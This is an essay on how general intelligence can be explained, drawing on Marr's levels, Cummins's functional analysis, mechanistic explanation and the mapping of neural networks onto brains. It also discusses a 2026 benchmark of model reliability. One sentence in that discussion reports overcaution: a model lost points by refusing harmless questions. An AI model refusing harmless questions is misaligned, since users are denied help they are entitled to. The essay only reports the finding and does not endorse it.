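# What counts as an explanation of general intelligence: architectures, mechanisms and interpretability

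## What does it mean to explain general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability of one system to do many different kinds of tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Humans have this ability, so one person can follow a recipe, settle a quarrel between neighbours and learn to read a balance sheet. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have a good deal of it too. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to explain general intelligence, and most of them point to parts of the system that has it. Depending on the field, these parts are the modules of a mind, the wiring of a brain, the layers of a neural network, or the small circuits that researchers find inside a trained network.

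Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum. It has to be precise enough that a proposed explanation could fail. The question "What explains general intelligence?" is not yet that precise, because people use it to ask at least three different things.

### Three questions under one name

Some people who ask for an explanation of general intelligence want to know why a single system can do many different tasks. Psychologists who work with mental tests usually want to know why people who score well on vocabulary also tend to score well on puzzles with shapes. They summarise such correlations with a single statistical factor, called the general factor or *g*. Engineers, and anyone choosing between two products, tend to ask why one system is more capable than another.

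Explaining why test scores correlate is different from explaining how a system does the tasks. Suppose a factory makes a thousand gadgets, each with three separate chips, one for arithmetic, one for translating Spanish and one for chess. The batteries vary in quality, and a weak battery slows all three chips. If every gadget takes a timed test in each subject, the scores will correlate positively, because gadgets with good batteries do better at everything. Battery quality explains the correlations but not how a chip translates Spanish.

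A little algebra makes the reason plain. For any one test, write a gadget's score as

x = a + λb + e

where a is the score that the chip reaches on an average battery, b is the amount by which this gadget's battery is better or worse than average, λ is the test's sensitivity to the battery, and e is luck. If luck on one test is independent of luck on another and of the battery, the covariance between two tests is λ₁λ₂Var(b). The term a has dropped out, and a is where all the translating and chess-playing is. Now fit every gadget with the same battery. Var(b) falls to zero and the correlations vanish, yet each gadget can still do everything it did before. So a population can have broad abilities and no general factor. It can also have a strong general factor without any general-purpose part, since these gadgets are only three specialists in one case.

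The question about comparison can be answered just as easily without answering the others. If one gadget beats another because it has a newer chess chip, the chip explains the difference between them but not what they have in common.

Psychologists have argued over a version of this point. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden considered latent variables such as *g*, which researchers infer from test scores rather than observe directly. They allowed that such a variable may cause differences between people, but denied that the usual models show it operating within any one person. They argued that a model must explicitly represent the processes in the individual to show that. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within individuals. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), a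 comment on his article, defends the interpretation in which the cause concerns only differences between people. The gadgets fit Weinberger's view, since a new battery would raise a single gadget's scores. But even if he is right about people, the questions remain separate, because someone could know exactly how much a better battery would help without knowing how the gadget plays chess.

### How uneven the ability is

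Even the question about ability needs to be more precise, because current AI systems have the ability unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task.

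The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, the probability that a model gives 16 correct answers out of 16 when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

Some drop would occur even if errors fell at random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster. They usually cluster on a single question, which is surprising because one might expect a model that is bad at counting to fail a whole family of counting questions. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model made errors on exactly one question and got the other three right on every try. In one family about spatial relations,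 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability. Part of their evidence is that these models get at least one answer right in nearly every family, but that is easy to do with 16 attempts. The isolated faulty questions are better evidence. Still, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, so the model lacks something it needs for those questions, even if it can answer nearly identical ones.

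The models also do poorly on different tasks than people do. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy correlated negatively (ρ = −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had trouble with counting objects and reading text in images. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

These figures show that "it can do many unlike tasks" is too vague a description of what needs explaining. The description must also specify which tasks the system can do, how consistently and under what conditions. A good explanation would then cover failures such as the miscounted mugs as well as the successes. The figures don't indicate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing. They also don't show how people would do on the strict measure,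 because the human volunteers answered only the original question in each family, once each.

In the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.4 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on the strict measure, and it lost 4.4 points by refusing harmless questions. These refusals explain part of the gap, but they don't explain how either model counts. For comparisons across many benchmarks, Molina (2026) points out in *What Is an Intelligent System?* that there is no consensus on which tasks a composite score should include or how much each should weigh, so "more capable" has no definite meaning until someone settles this.

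### Architecture, weights and knowledge

People very often explain ability by describing an architecture. The term was applied first to buildings, then to computers, and then to minds. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, finds that in all three cases it means a fixed framework that permits and limits a range of variations, as a building's walls stay in place while the furniture moves. He writes this as system = architecture + variations.

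A cognitive architecture is a theory, usually in the form of a running program, of the fixed memories, modules and learning processes that all of a mind's tasks share. Knowledge and skills are the parts that change. A network architecture is the design of a neural network before training: its layers, their connections and the operations they perform. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Neuroscientists also use "architecture" for the brain's regions and the fibres that link them. In the brain, the fixed parts are hard to separate from the learned ones, because learning alters the connections themselves.

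These frameworks differ a great deal in how much they specify. A cognitive architecture typically defines what kinds of memory a system has and how it chooses its next step, while a network architecture leaves most of that to training.

The word "architecture" is also ambiguous, which causes confusion in arguments about AI. Rosenbloom observes that a program running on one architecture can itself be the architecture for another layer on top. A language model is like this. Its weights vary during training, but once a company has released the model, they usually stay fixed and only the user's input changes. The design and the weights together then serve as the architecture. Someone who credits a model's abilities to "the architecture" may therefore mean the design alone, or the design plus billions of learned weights, which is nearly everything in the model.

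A network's weights also differ from its knowledge, which is what it has learned, such as that Madrid is in Spain or how to carry a digit in a sum. The weights are numbers that encode this knowledge, but reading them would not reveal it, and two networks with quite different weights may encode the same fact. In many cognitive architectures, a programmer can read the knowledge directly because someone wrote it as rules.

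An architecture alone produces no behaviour. Rosenbloom makes this point about cognitive architectures, which produce results comparable to human performance only after someone adds knowledge and skills for a task. An architecture is therefore at most part of an explanation of ability, and how large a part varies from case to case.

### Deriving, intervening and looking back

Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s onward set the terms of the modern debate, thought of an explanation as an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out his conditions. The premises must be true and include at least one law of nature that the argument needs, and a description of what is being explained must follow from them. For example, an astronomer can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and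 the planet's present position and velocity. On Hempel's view, the derivation explains the position because it shows that the position was to be expected.

An argument can meet all of Hempel's conditions without explaining its conclusion. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. The laws of light imply a shadow of 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. But we can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow and the angle. That argument meets all the conditions too, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres high. In a different kind of counterexample, from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so his not being pregnant follows from a true generalisation, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

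On the usual view, an explanation has to cite causes, so deriving or predicting something is not enough to explain it. This matters for intelligence because much of the evidence supports prediction equally well in both directions. A vocabulary score predicts a puzzle score, for example, and vice versa. One might be a cause of the other, but the prediction does not show that it is.

James Woodward's test is about causes. If someone cites C to explain E, the explanation should show how E would have been different if an intervention had changed C. An intervention is a manipulation of C that affects E, if at all, only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field's strength is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ here is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance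 from the wire and ε₀ is a physical constant. Physicists can derive this formula from Coulomb's law, and they can use the same law to work out what the field would be if the wire carried more charge or were bent into a loop. Painting the wire would not change the field, so the wire's colour has no place in the explanation. The pills fail the test for the same reason, since the man would not be pregnant without them either.

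Explanations that pass can hold over wider or narrower ranges of conditions. The law relating a spring's pull to its extension fails if the spring is stretched too far, whereas Newton's law of gravity holds across an enormous range of masses and distances.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports an intervention of this kind. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with more and with less "thinking", the intermediate text that a model generates before it answers. When they cut the thinking of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. For this model, thinking therefore has a large effect on reliability in symbolic tasks and very little effect in vision. Correlations between benchmarks could not have established this causal difference, but the experiment doesn't show what happens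 during the thinking. Similarly, a randomised trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how. Philosophers have proposed two main ways to explain how an ability works. Functional analysis breaks it into simpler abilities, while mechanistic explanation identifies the organised parts and activities that produce it.

A request for causes can also be about either how something came to be or how it works now. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses memory for personal events as its example. An explanation of how children develop this capacity will mention the growth of certain brain regions and conversations with parents, while an explanation of how a person encodes such a memory has to describe working parts and what they do. These accounts do not compete, but it is easy to pass one off as the other. "The model can translate because it learned from a great deal of translated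 text" may be true as history, but it explains very little about what happens in the network during a translation.

### Marr's levels

The most widely used scheme for explaining how a system currently works comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register to introduce it, and argued that fully understanding the machine requires answers at three levels.

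Marr's top level of explanation covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them, and Marr explains why by starting from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring its cost back to zero. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition.

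As pure algebra, the four properties that Marr lists do not quite single out addition. A till that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root would have all four, yet it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. A fact about money rules this till out, since a shopper who pays for two piles separately spends the sum of the two payments. So even here, the reason for the computation lies partly outside the machine.

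The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm. The till might use decimal numerals, start with the units column and carry when a column exceeds 9. With Roman numerals, it would need a different procedure. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the algorithm. The till uses transistors, while a child may follow the same algorithm with pencil and paper.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that all three levels concern the same mechanism and differ in the questions researchers ask about it. They caution against picturing the levels as wholes and parts, with the computation on top and the neurons inside it.

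Whether the top level explains anything is disputed. On one common reading, it only states what needs explaining, and the explanation begins with the algorithm. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that this reading leaves out why the system computes what it does. Their example is a brainstem network that integrates signals about how fast the eyes are moving to produce signals about where the eyes should be. It integrates because eye position is the integral of eye velocity, and a network that computed something else would send the eyes to the wrong place. That seems right, and a wiring diagram would not give this kind of understanding. Marr himself compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

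For general intelligence, though, almost nothing is settled at the top level. Molina collects several definitions, including Goertzel's definition of intelligence as the achievement of complex goals in complex environments. None of them picks out a function the way shoppers' habits pick out addition for a till. Researchers who study the algorithm or hardware of general intelligence therefore have no agreed account of what is being computed.

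Marr also observed that different algorithms fail in very different ways under strain, which makes errors useful evidence. The reversed order of difficulty in *Humanity's First Exam* therefore suggests that current models do not do these tasks the way people do, although it does not show what they do instead. Marr also complained that early AI researchers treated a program that could perform a task as a theory of the task, even though often nobody could tell whether the program would handle a new case without running it. The same is true of the spatial question that 15 of 18 models got wrong. Engineers had complete access to every weight in their own companies' models, but discovering the failure still required asking the models the question.

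We can know all the parts of a system and still lack an explanation of what it does. A bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it, and the gas law describes how a heated gas expands without explaining why. Explanations of intelligence can also be circular. Molina points out that people call a system intelligent because it uses AI methods, but call the methods AI because they designed them to produce intelligent behaviour. A diagram of a mind with a box marked "reasoning" may be no better, if all anyone can say about the box is that it does the reasoning. Some diagrams of this kind are good science, though, so we need a way to tell when a description of a system's parts explains an ability and when it only renames it.

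## How much of a mechanism must an explanation describe?

Functional analysis explains an ability through simpler ones. The standard account is Robert Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975), which uses the example of an assembly line. Each worker can do one simple task, and the line makes a finished product when all the workers do their tasks in the right order.

### Multiplying 27 by 32

A later paper, Cummins's *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), mentions a case that is easier to follow: a person multiplying 27 by 32. Someone who learned long multiplication at school starts with 27 × 2. Two sevens are 14, so she writes 4 and carries 1. Two twos are 4, and the carried 1 makes 5, so the first row is 54. She does the same with the 3, gets 81, and writes it one place to the left because the 3 stands for 30. Then she adds 54 and 810 to get 864. She only has to know the products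 of single digits, carry, shift a row and add up columns, and none of these steps requires her to multiply one two-digit number by another.

Cummins gave three conditions that make an analysis worth having, all of them matters of degree. The sub-abilities should be simpler than the ability they explain, they should differ from it in kind, and it should take a fairly intricate organisation to produce the ability from them. Long multiplication only partly differs in kind from its sub-abilities, because the person still has to multiply single digits. But most adults remember that three sevens are 21, so even that step is recall. The difference is greater in a chip. Chips work in binary, where the only digits are 0 and 1, so the whole times table is a switch that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1.

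Cummins described a true but nearly worthless analysis, which explains the characteristic noise of a mammal's circulatory system by saying that each part makes a noise and the noises combine. It explains little because the parts' abilities are of the same kind as the whole's and about as simple, and there is hardly any organisation to describe. A diagram of a mind has the same fault if it leaves all of the mind's intelligence to a box labelled "reasoning".

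When a system's organisation explains most of what it does, its materials matter less. Cummins concluded that a person and a machine may solve a problem for substantially the same reason, whereas a bell and a synthesiser that make similar sounds do so for different reasons.

An analysis can also be right about one machine and wrong about another that gives the same answers. Cummins imagined two machines that multiply. One uses the school method, and the other uses repeated addition, so it gets 27 × 32 by adding up thirty-two 27s. The adding machine takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The school-method machine takes about the same time for both, because 12 and 24 have two digits each. These times show which theory fits which machine, even though nobody would build a theory of multiplication to explain them.

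Even so, timing can mislead. Someone could build a machine that uses the school method, works out how long repeated addition would have taken, and waits that long before answering. Disabling the timer without touching the multiplier could expose it. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about mental images. People take longer to rotate an imagined shape through a larger angle, which may be because they are turning something like a picture in their heads, or because they are estimating how long a real object would take to turn.

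For this reason, Cummins required an analysis to end in abilities that we can explain by how the actual system is built. Otherwise, he argued, we have no reason to think that we have analysed the ability as it exists in that system.

Multiplication is an easy case in one respect, because anyone can say what the right answers are before knowing how a machine gets them. Cummins pointed out that this isn't true of chess. Good players make different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on different days, so in practice the only way to specify a chess-playing function is to write an algorithm for one. Two explanations of chess ability are then hard to compare, because each has its own version of what it explains. General intelligence is surely more like chess than multiplication in this respect.

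### From sub-abilities to working parts

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes what it takes to explain an actual system in biology. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they regularly produce some change. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities. An explanation of the signal has to include the activities as well as the entities, and it can't leave out a step, because each stage has to produce the next.

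No description of a mechanism covers every lower level. Machamer and colleagues observe that each field stops at parts and activities it regards as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for instance, rarely use quantum mechanics to explain a chemical bond.

Machamer and colleagues call a description a mechanism schema when it leaves out details that the writer could supply if asked, such as a biologist's "DNA → RNA → protein". A mechanism sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody can fill yet. For example, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins showed the energy source and where in the cell assembly happens, but no step that would put the amino acids in the right order.

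James Watson's 1954 diagram included such a step, which Zamecnik's account lacked. Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each kind of amino acid fits into its own. The idea proved wrong because the RNA in ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA was very different.

Long multiplication can be described in several ways, each useful for different purposes. A box diagram shows digit products, carrying, shifting and adding as separate parts. The algorithm lists every step and specifies the numerals. The wiring plan of a chip shows every switch and connection.

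The box diagram fits a schoolchild and a simple binary chip equally well. If someone disables carrying, we can predict from the diagram that only multiplications that need a carry will go wrong, but we need the algorithm to know which ones those are. In decimal, 27 × 32 needs carries and 12 × 13 doesn't. The reverse is true in binary, where 32 is 100000, so the chip can multiply 27 by 32 just by moving the digits of 27 five places to the left.

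| What has gone wrong | 27 × 32 | 12 × 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 864 | 156 |
| A person drops every carry | 654 | 156 |
| A binary chip has every carry forced to 0 | 864 | 92 |
| A binary chip has the output wire worth 32 stuck at 0 | 832 | 156 |

The last row depends on the wiring plan. With the algorithm we can work out what follows if the digit worth 32 is always 0, but we need the plan to know which wire to cut to make it 0. Even with the plan, an engineer could simulate the chip perfectly without realising that it multiplies, if nobody has labelled the wires with the digits they stand for.

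Machamer and colleagues add that an algorithm itself becomes a mechanism once it runs on a computer. A program that simulates protein synthesis is a very different mechanism from a cell, and it makes no protein. But a program for long multiplication does multiply, so it is easy to mistake for an explanation of how people multiply.

### The mapping requirement

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) turned the mechanist view into a test of whether a model explains a phenomenon. The model's variables must correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. A model without these correspondences redescribes the phenomenon but does not explain it.

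One of the models they discuss, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, is about moving both hands at once. If you wag your two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and go faster and faster, at some speed they will switch to moving as mirror images, whether you want them to or not. The model describes this with one variable, φ, the phase difference between the fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

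Mirror movement is φ = 0 and parallel movement is φ = π. Close to φ = π, a small deviation ε changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it shrinks only if 4b is greater than a. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. When it drops below 1/4, parallel movement becomes unstable and the fingers switch to mirror movement. Mirror movement is stable at any speed, consistent with people not switching when they start that way.

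The equation is accurate, but φ is just a measure of the behaviour itself, and Kaplan and Craver find nothing in the brain or the hands that a and b correspond to. So on their view the model doesn't explain the switch.

That may seem harsh, since the model relates the switch to speed, which we can change. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, answer a similar complaint with the example of a balloon that pops because someone heated it with a hairdryer. The gas law, pV = nRT, doesn't explain why heated gases expand, but it helps explain why this balloon popped, because it relates the volume of the gas to its temperature, which the hairdryer raised. By the same reasoning, the finger equation can help explain why someone's fingers switched at a particular moment, but not why human hands behave this way. Siegel and Craver apply the mapping requirement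 only to the second type of question, about how a system works.

The equation z = xy predicts every answer that a working multiplication chip gives, but it doesn't describe any steps between the inputs and the output. An explanation that says a machine uses long multiplication, as taught in school, is more specific because it also describes those steps. If the machine multiplies 27 by 32 this way, at some moment it must hold both 54 and 810, and changing the 54 to 55 at that moment must change the answer from 864 to 865.

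Finding 54 and 810 somewhere inside the machine isn't enough. A machine that repeatedly adds 27 also produces them, as its second and thirtieth totals, but it never needs to hold both at once. Formal causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise for neural networks.

### Can a functional model explain without a mapping?

In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued from the mechanist view that functional analyses are themselves mechanism sketches. If a psychologist claims that people carry digits, she is committed to something in the brain doing the carrying, even if she has no idea what. Her analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation once neuroscientists fill in the missing parts, and it is wrong if nothing in the brain could do the job.

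Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, rejects this. He argues that Craver's own standards for a good mechanistic model, such as distinguishing how a system actually works from how it might work, apply to models in general. He also argues that functional analyses in Cummins's style can meet these standards without describing a system's components.

Cummins had already noticed that we can analyse an ability into simpler abilities without analysing the thing that has it into parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and we explain this by pointing to simple things she can do, like stirring, which are abilities of the whole cook. Similarly, Cummins wrote that his ability to multiply 2 by 7 was not, as far as anyone knew, an ability of one of his components.

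*Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, a blog post, argues that the location of parts matters in a mechanism, and that moving one even slightly may stop the whole from working. Psychological models are also hierarchical, but their hierarchy does not consist of small things inside larger ones.

For example, when an ordinary computer runs a multiplication program, the same circuit may add up the columns and add in the carries, and the carried digit may sit at a different memory address on each run. The machine may therefore have no part dedicated to carrying. Yet an engineer could find the carried digit at a given moment, change it, and get exactly the wrong answer that the algorithm would give with that digit changed.

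How much the two sides disagree therefore depends on what counts as a part. Hochstein writes in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that today's mechanists allow a mechanism's parts to be spread out and have unclear boundaries. On that view, the carried digit counts as a component, and a functional analysis that describes it correctly passes the mapping test.

The philosopher Michael Silberstein objects that if mechanists give up on breaking systems into parts with definite locations, their view becomes trivial. The view does become weaker, but it still rules out any analysis with a step that corresponds to nothing anyone could find and change. The school method fails this test as an account of the machine that only adds.

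Weiskopf is right that a psychologist can have good evidence for a carrying step without knowing anything about brains. If someone keeps answering 654, that is evidence about how she multiplies. But it is also evidence that something in her normally keeps track of the carried digit, which is most of what Piccinini and Craver need. Psychologists can also map their own models onto the brain, as with ACT-R, a cognitive architecture whose modules researchers have matched to brain regions.

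### Is more detail better?

Kaplan wrote in 2011 that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. This encouraged the view that, if a model explains by mapping onto a mechanism, the best model would map onto all of it, down to the last molecule. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, called this view "the more details the better" and argued against it in 2014.

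Craver and Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details count, and that the question determines which details are relevant. If we ask why someone wrote 654 rather than 864, the missing carries are relevant. The colour of her pencil isn't, and neither is the chemistry of her neurons, unless it stopped her from carrying.

It is not entirely clear what this reply commits them to. Hochstein takes them to hold that a model explains more if it identifies more of the relevant features. Siegel and Craver deny that the mapping requirement implies this. They say it only separates models that describe a phenomenon from models that also reveal something about the underlying mechanism. On this reading, the requirement is easy to meet and doesn't help us choose between two models that meet it.

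Other philosophers think that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued for this in 2013, using a pattern of connections that is common in the gene networks of bacteria. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Because Y takes time to build up, Z switches on after a long burst of X but not a short one. Anything wired like this, with a similar delay, will not respond to short bursts, whether it is made of genes, neurons or transistors. This explanation still describes a mechanism, but it leaves out what the parts are made of.

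Chirimuuta's own example is a more direct challenge to the mechanists. Many neurons seem to carry out a computation called normalisation, which divides a neuron's input by the pooled input of its neighbours. A common version is

Rᵢ = Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ Dⱼⁿ)

where Rᵢ is the response of neuron i, Dᵢ is the input that drives it, the sum runs over the neurons in the pool, and σ and n are constants. Neuroscientists have found responses that fit this formula in places as different as the visual cortex of mammals and the smell system of fruit flies, where the circuits behind it are probably not the same. Chirimuuta argues that the formula can explain why neurons respond as they do because it is an efficient way to encode signals. Neighbouring neurons receive overlapping information, and dividing by the pool removes some of the repetition. Nothing in this explanation takes a mechanism apart.

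Hochstein reports that Kaplan and Craver count such explanations as abstract mechanistic ones, limited by what they leave out. It seems simpler to say that these explanations answer a different question, the one at Marr's top level about why a system computes what it does. We can use the efficiency of normalisation to suggest what might happen if a species evolved among images with different statistics, but not to predict what will happen if a drug blocks a particular synapse. Similarly, schools teach long multiplication because multiplying by 4,325 then takes four rows of working instead of thousands of additions. That is a good explanation of why the method is taught, but it doesn't help us predict what happens when a wire breaks in a machine that uses it.

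Robert Batterman and Collin Rice gave the most radical defence of leaving details out of an explanation in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a crude computer model of a fluid, in which identical particles move along a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. On a large scale the model flows much like a real fluid, although no real fluid is made of particles moving on a grid.

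A mechanist could say that the model works because it shares a few relevant features with real fluids, such as the conservation of momentum. Batterman and Rice reply that this leaves open the main question of why only those features matter. In their view, the explanation for the shared behaviour is a mathematical demonstration that systems can differ in almost every detail and still behave alike on a large scale.

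Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscience also contains explanations of this type and that they don't fit the mechanist account. In her example, detailed models of many different neurons reduce to the same simple equation. The reduction shows why the neurons' molecular differences don't affect a firing pattern they share.

The multiplication example is a small case of this. The person and the chip both get 864 because 27 × 32 = 27 × 30 + 27 × 2 in any notation, and more generally because we can split a number into parts, multiply each part and add the results. A wiring plan would add nothing to that explanation, though it would help a lot in explaining why a damaged chip gives 92 for 12 × 13.

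People and language models differ in nearly everything they are made of. If they owe their general abilities to something they share, an explanation of those abilities will leave out most of the detail about both. But someone would have to show that those details don't matter, as physicists have for fluids, and nobody has done this for general intelligence.

### Choosing the right parts

*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) makes almost the opposite complaint from Chirimuuta's. It argues that the mechanists' standards are too weak because they let in explanations nobody would accept.

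Franklin-Hall's example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, the molecules bind to channels in the cell's membrane, the channels open, sodium rushes in, and more channels open in a wave along the cell. She then imagines cutting the neuron into four equal chunks. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitter. This account is true and describes organised parts that act on one another, but it is obviously a poor explanation.

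Craver proposed that a part is a real component, rather than an arbitrary piece, if changing it can change what the whole does and activating the whole can change what the part does. Franklin-Hall shows that a quarter of a neuron easily passes this test. It also passes if we require a part's relevant properties to be as stable as the behaviour they help to explain. Mechanists could reply that the right parts are the ones scientists use, but she compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

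Dividing a neuron into quarters doesn't meet Cummins's conditions for explaining how it passes on a signal, because each quarter also contributes by passing on a signal. As with the noise of the circulatory system, the parts do the same kind of thing as the whole. Opening when a molecule binds and letting sodium through do meet the conditions, because they are simpler abilities of a different kind. Cutting a multiplying chip into four strips would explain its multiplication just as badly, because each strip would do an arbitrary fragment of the multiplication that is hardly easier to describe than the whole.

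The conditions don't solve the whole problem, though. Cummins offered them as measures of how interesting an analysis is, and some odd ways of dividing up a system would still satisfy them. It also helps to ask whether an analysis lets us predict what would happen if someone interfered with the system. The textbook account lets us predict what a poison that blocks sodium channels will do to the neuron, but the four chunks don't, unless we are also told how the poison affects a chunk.

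But we could answer even more questions of that sort with a model of every atom in the neuron. Many mechanists want to explain a system by its immediate parts and then stop, and Franklin-Hall objects to this too. If going down one level improves an explanation, she asks, why wouldn't going down to the bottom improve it further?

A precise question gives us some reason to stop adding detail. To explain why a person who drops her carries when multiplying writes 654, we need the digits and the steps, and a list of her atoms would not make that answer more certain. Someone who believes that the deepest explanation is always the best can reply that we stop there only because human minds can't grasp the full explanation. Franklin-Hall doesn't think mechanists have refuted that reply. The multiplication example doesn't refute it either, because it shows only that we can answer some questions completely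 without describing lower levels.

### Mapping artificial networks onto brains

The choice of parts is a practical problem for neuroscientists who use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared image-classifying networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. Although they had optimised the networks to recognise objects, not to imitate neurons, weighted sums of the activity in the top layer of their best network predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, once they had allowed for noise.

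In their two-part paper *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021), Rosa Cao and Yamins consider whether such a network explains how monkeys recognise objects. They accept Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement and add two conditions.

The model has to be detailed enough to run, taking in actual images and producing the behaviour. A diagram with a box marked "find the edges" doesn't qualify until somebody specifies how the edges are found. A network can qualify without any account of the molecules in a synapse, because it runs without that detail.

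The other condition is about how closely a model has to match a brain. Cao and Yamins argue that we should judge this match by the standard we use to compare two animals' brains. The brains of two monkeys don't correspond neuron by neuron. Usually the best we can do is predict a neuron's activity in one monkey from a weighted combination of neurons in the other, so it would be unreasonable to demand a closer match from a network. Similarly, two children who use the school method of long multiplication may remember their carries differently, one by muttering them and the other by picturing them, but we would still say that they multiply in the same way.

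In the second part of the paper, Cao and Yamins explain why a network and a brain would resemble each other. They argue that a hard task can be done in only a limited number of ways, so a network trained on a task that matters to an animal is likely to end up with some of the same solutions as the animal's brain. If so, the task helps to explain why the brain is organised as it is.

It seems fair to compare networks with brains by the standard we use to compare brains with each other, but a good statistical fit is weak evidence for the causal half of the mapping requirement. A researcher who searched for activity matching 54 and 810 would find both numbers even in a machine that only adds. She would have to change something in the machine to tell whether it only adds.

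In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to design images that would make chosen neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire more strongly than natural images do, and many of the neurons did. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the experiment changed only the images the monkey saw. It doesn't show that cutting a connection in the monkey's brain would cause the same mistakes as cutting the matching connection in the network.

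Even a perfect mapping might leave us without an explanation anyone could understand. Cummins pointed out in 2000 that we can train a network to do a task we have no idea how to do, and still have little idea how the network does it. He added that neuroscientists are still better off with such a network, because it is much easier to study than a living brain.

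## Do cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R explain intelligence?

In 1973 Allen Newell, who helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, warned that the results of psychologists' experiments would not add up to an account of a whole mind. Psychologists would discover an effect, argue for years over rival theories of it, and then move on to another.

Newell complained that a theory can fit its own experiments and still be impossible as part of a working mind. One of his examples was short-term memory. Psychologists had proposed various limits on how much it holds and tested them on lists of words or digits, but nobody had shown that, with such a limit, "it is possible for the human to function intelligently". A theory might correctly predict which words people forget from a list but also imply that they can't keep track of a story. The theory would be wrong, since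 people do follow stories, but no experiment with lists would reveal the error.

Newell's remedy was to build one system and make it do every task. If the same memory, with the same limits and speeds, has to serve for word lists, stories, arithmetic and driving, a theorist can't rescue a model of one task with an assumption that would ruin the others. Newell set out this programme in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, where the cognitive architecture is the part that all tasks share. The programme addresses why a single system can do many different tasks, which theories of single effects don't.

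In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures. Psychologists have tested ACT-R more widely than any other, and Newell worked on Soar.

### One step of multiplication in ACT-R

ACT-R grew out of a theory that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1976. It has separate modules for seeing, moving the hands, tracking the current goal and remembering facts. Each module has a buffer that holds one item at a time. The system's skills are if-then rules, called productions, that can respond only to what is in the buffers.

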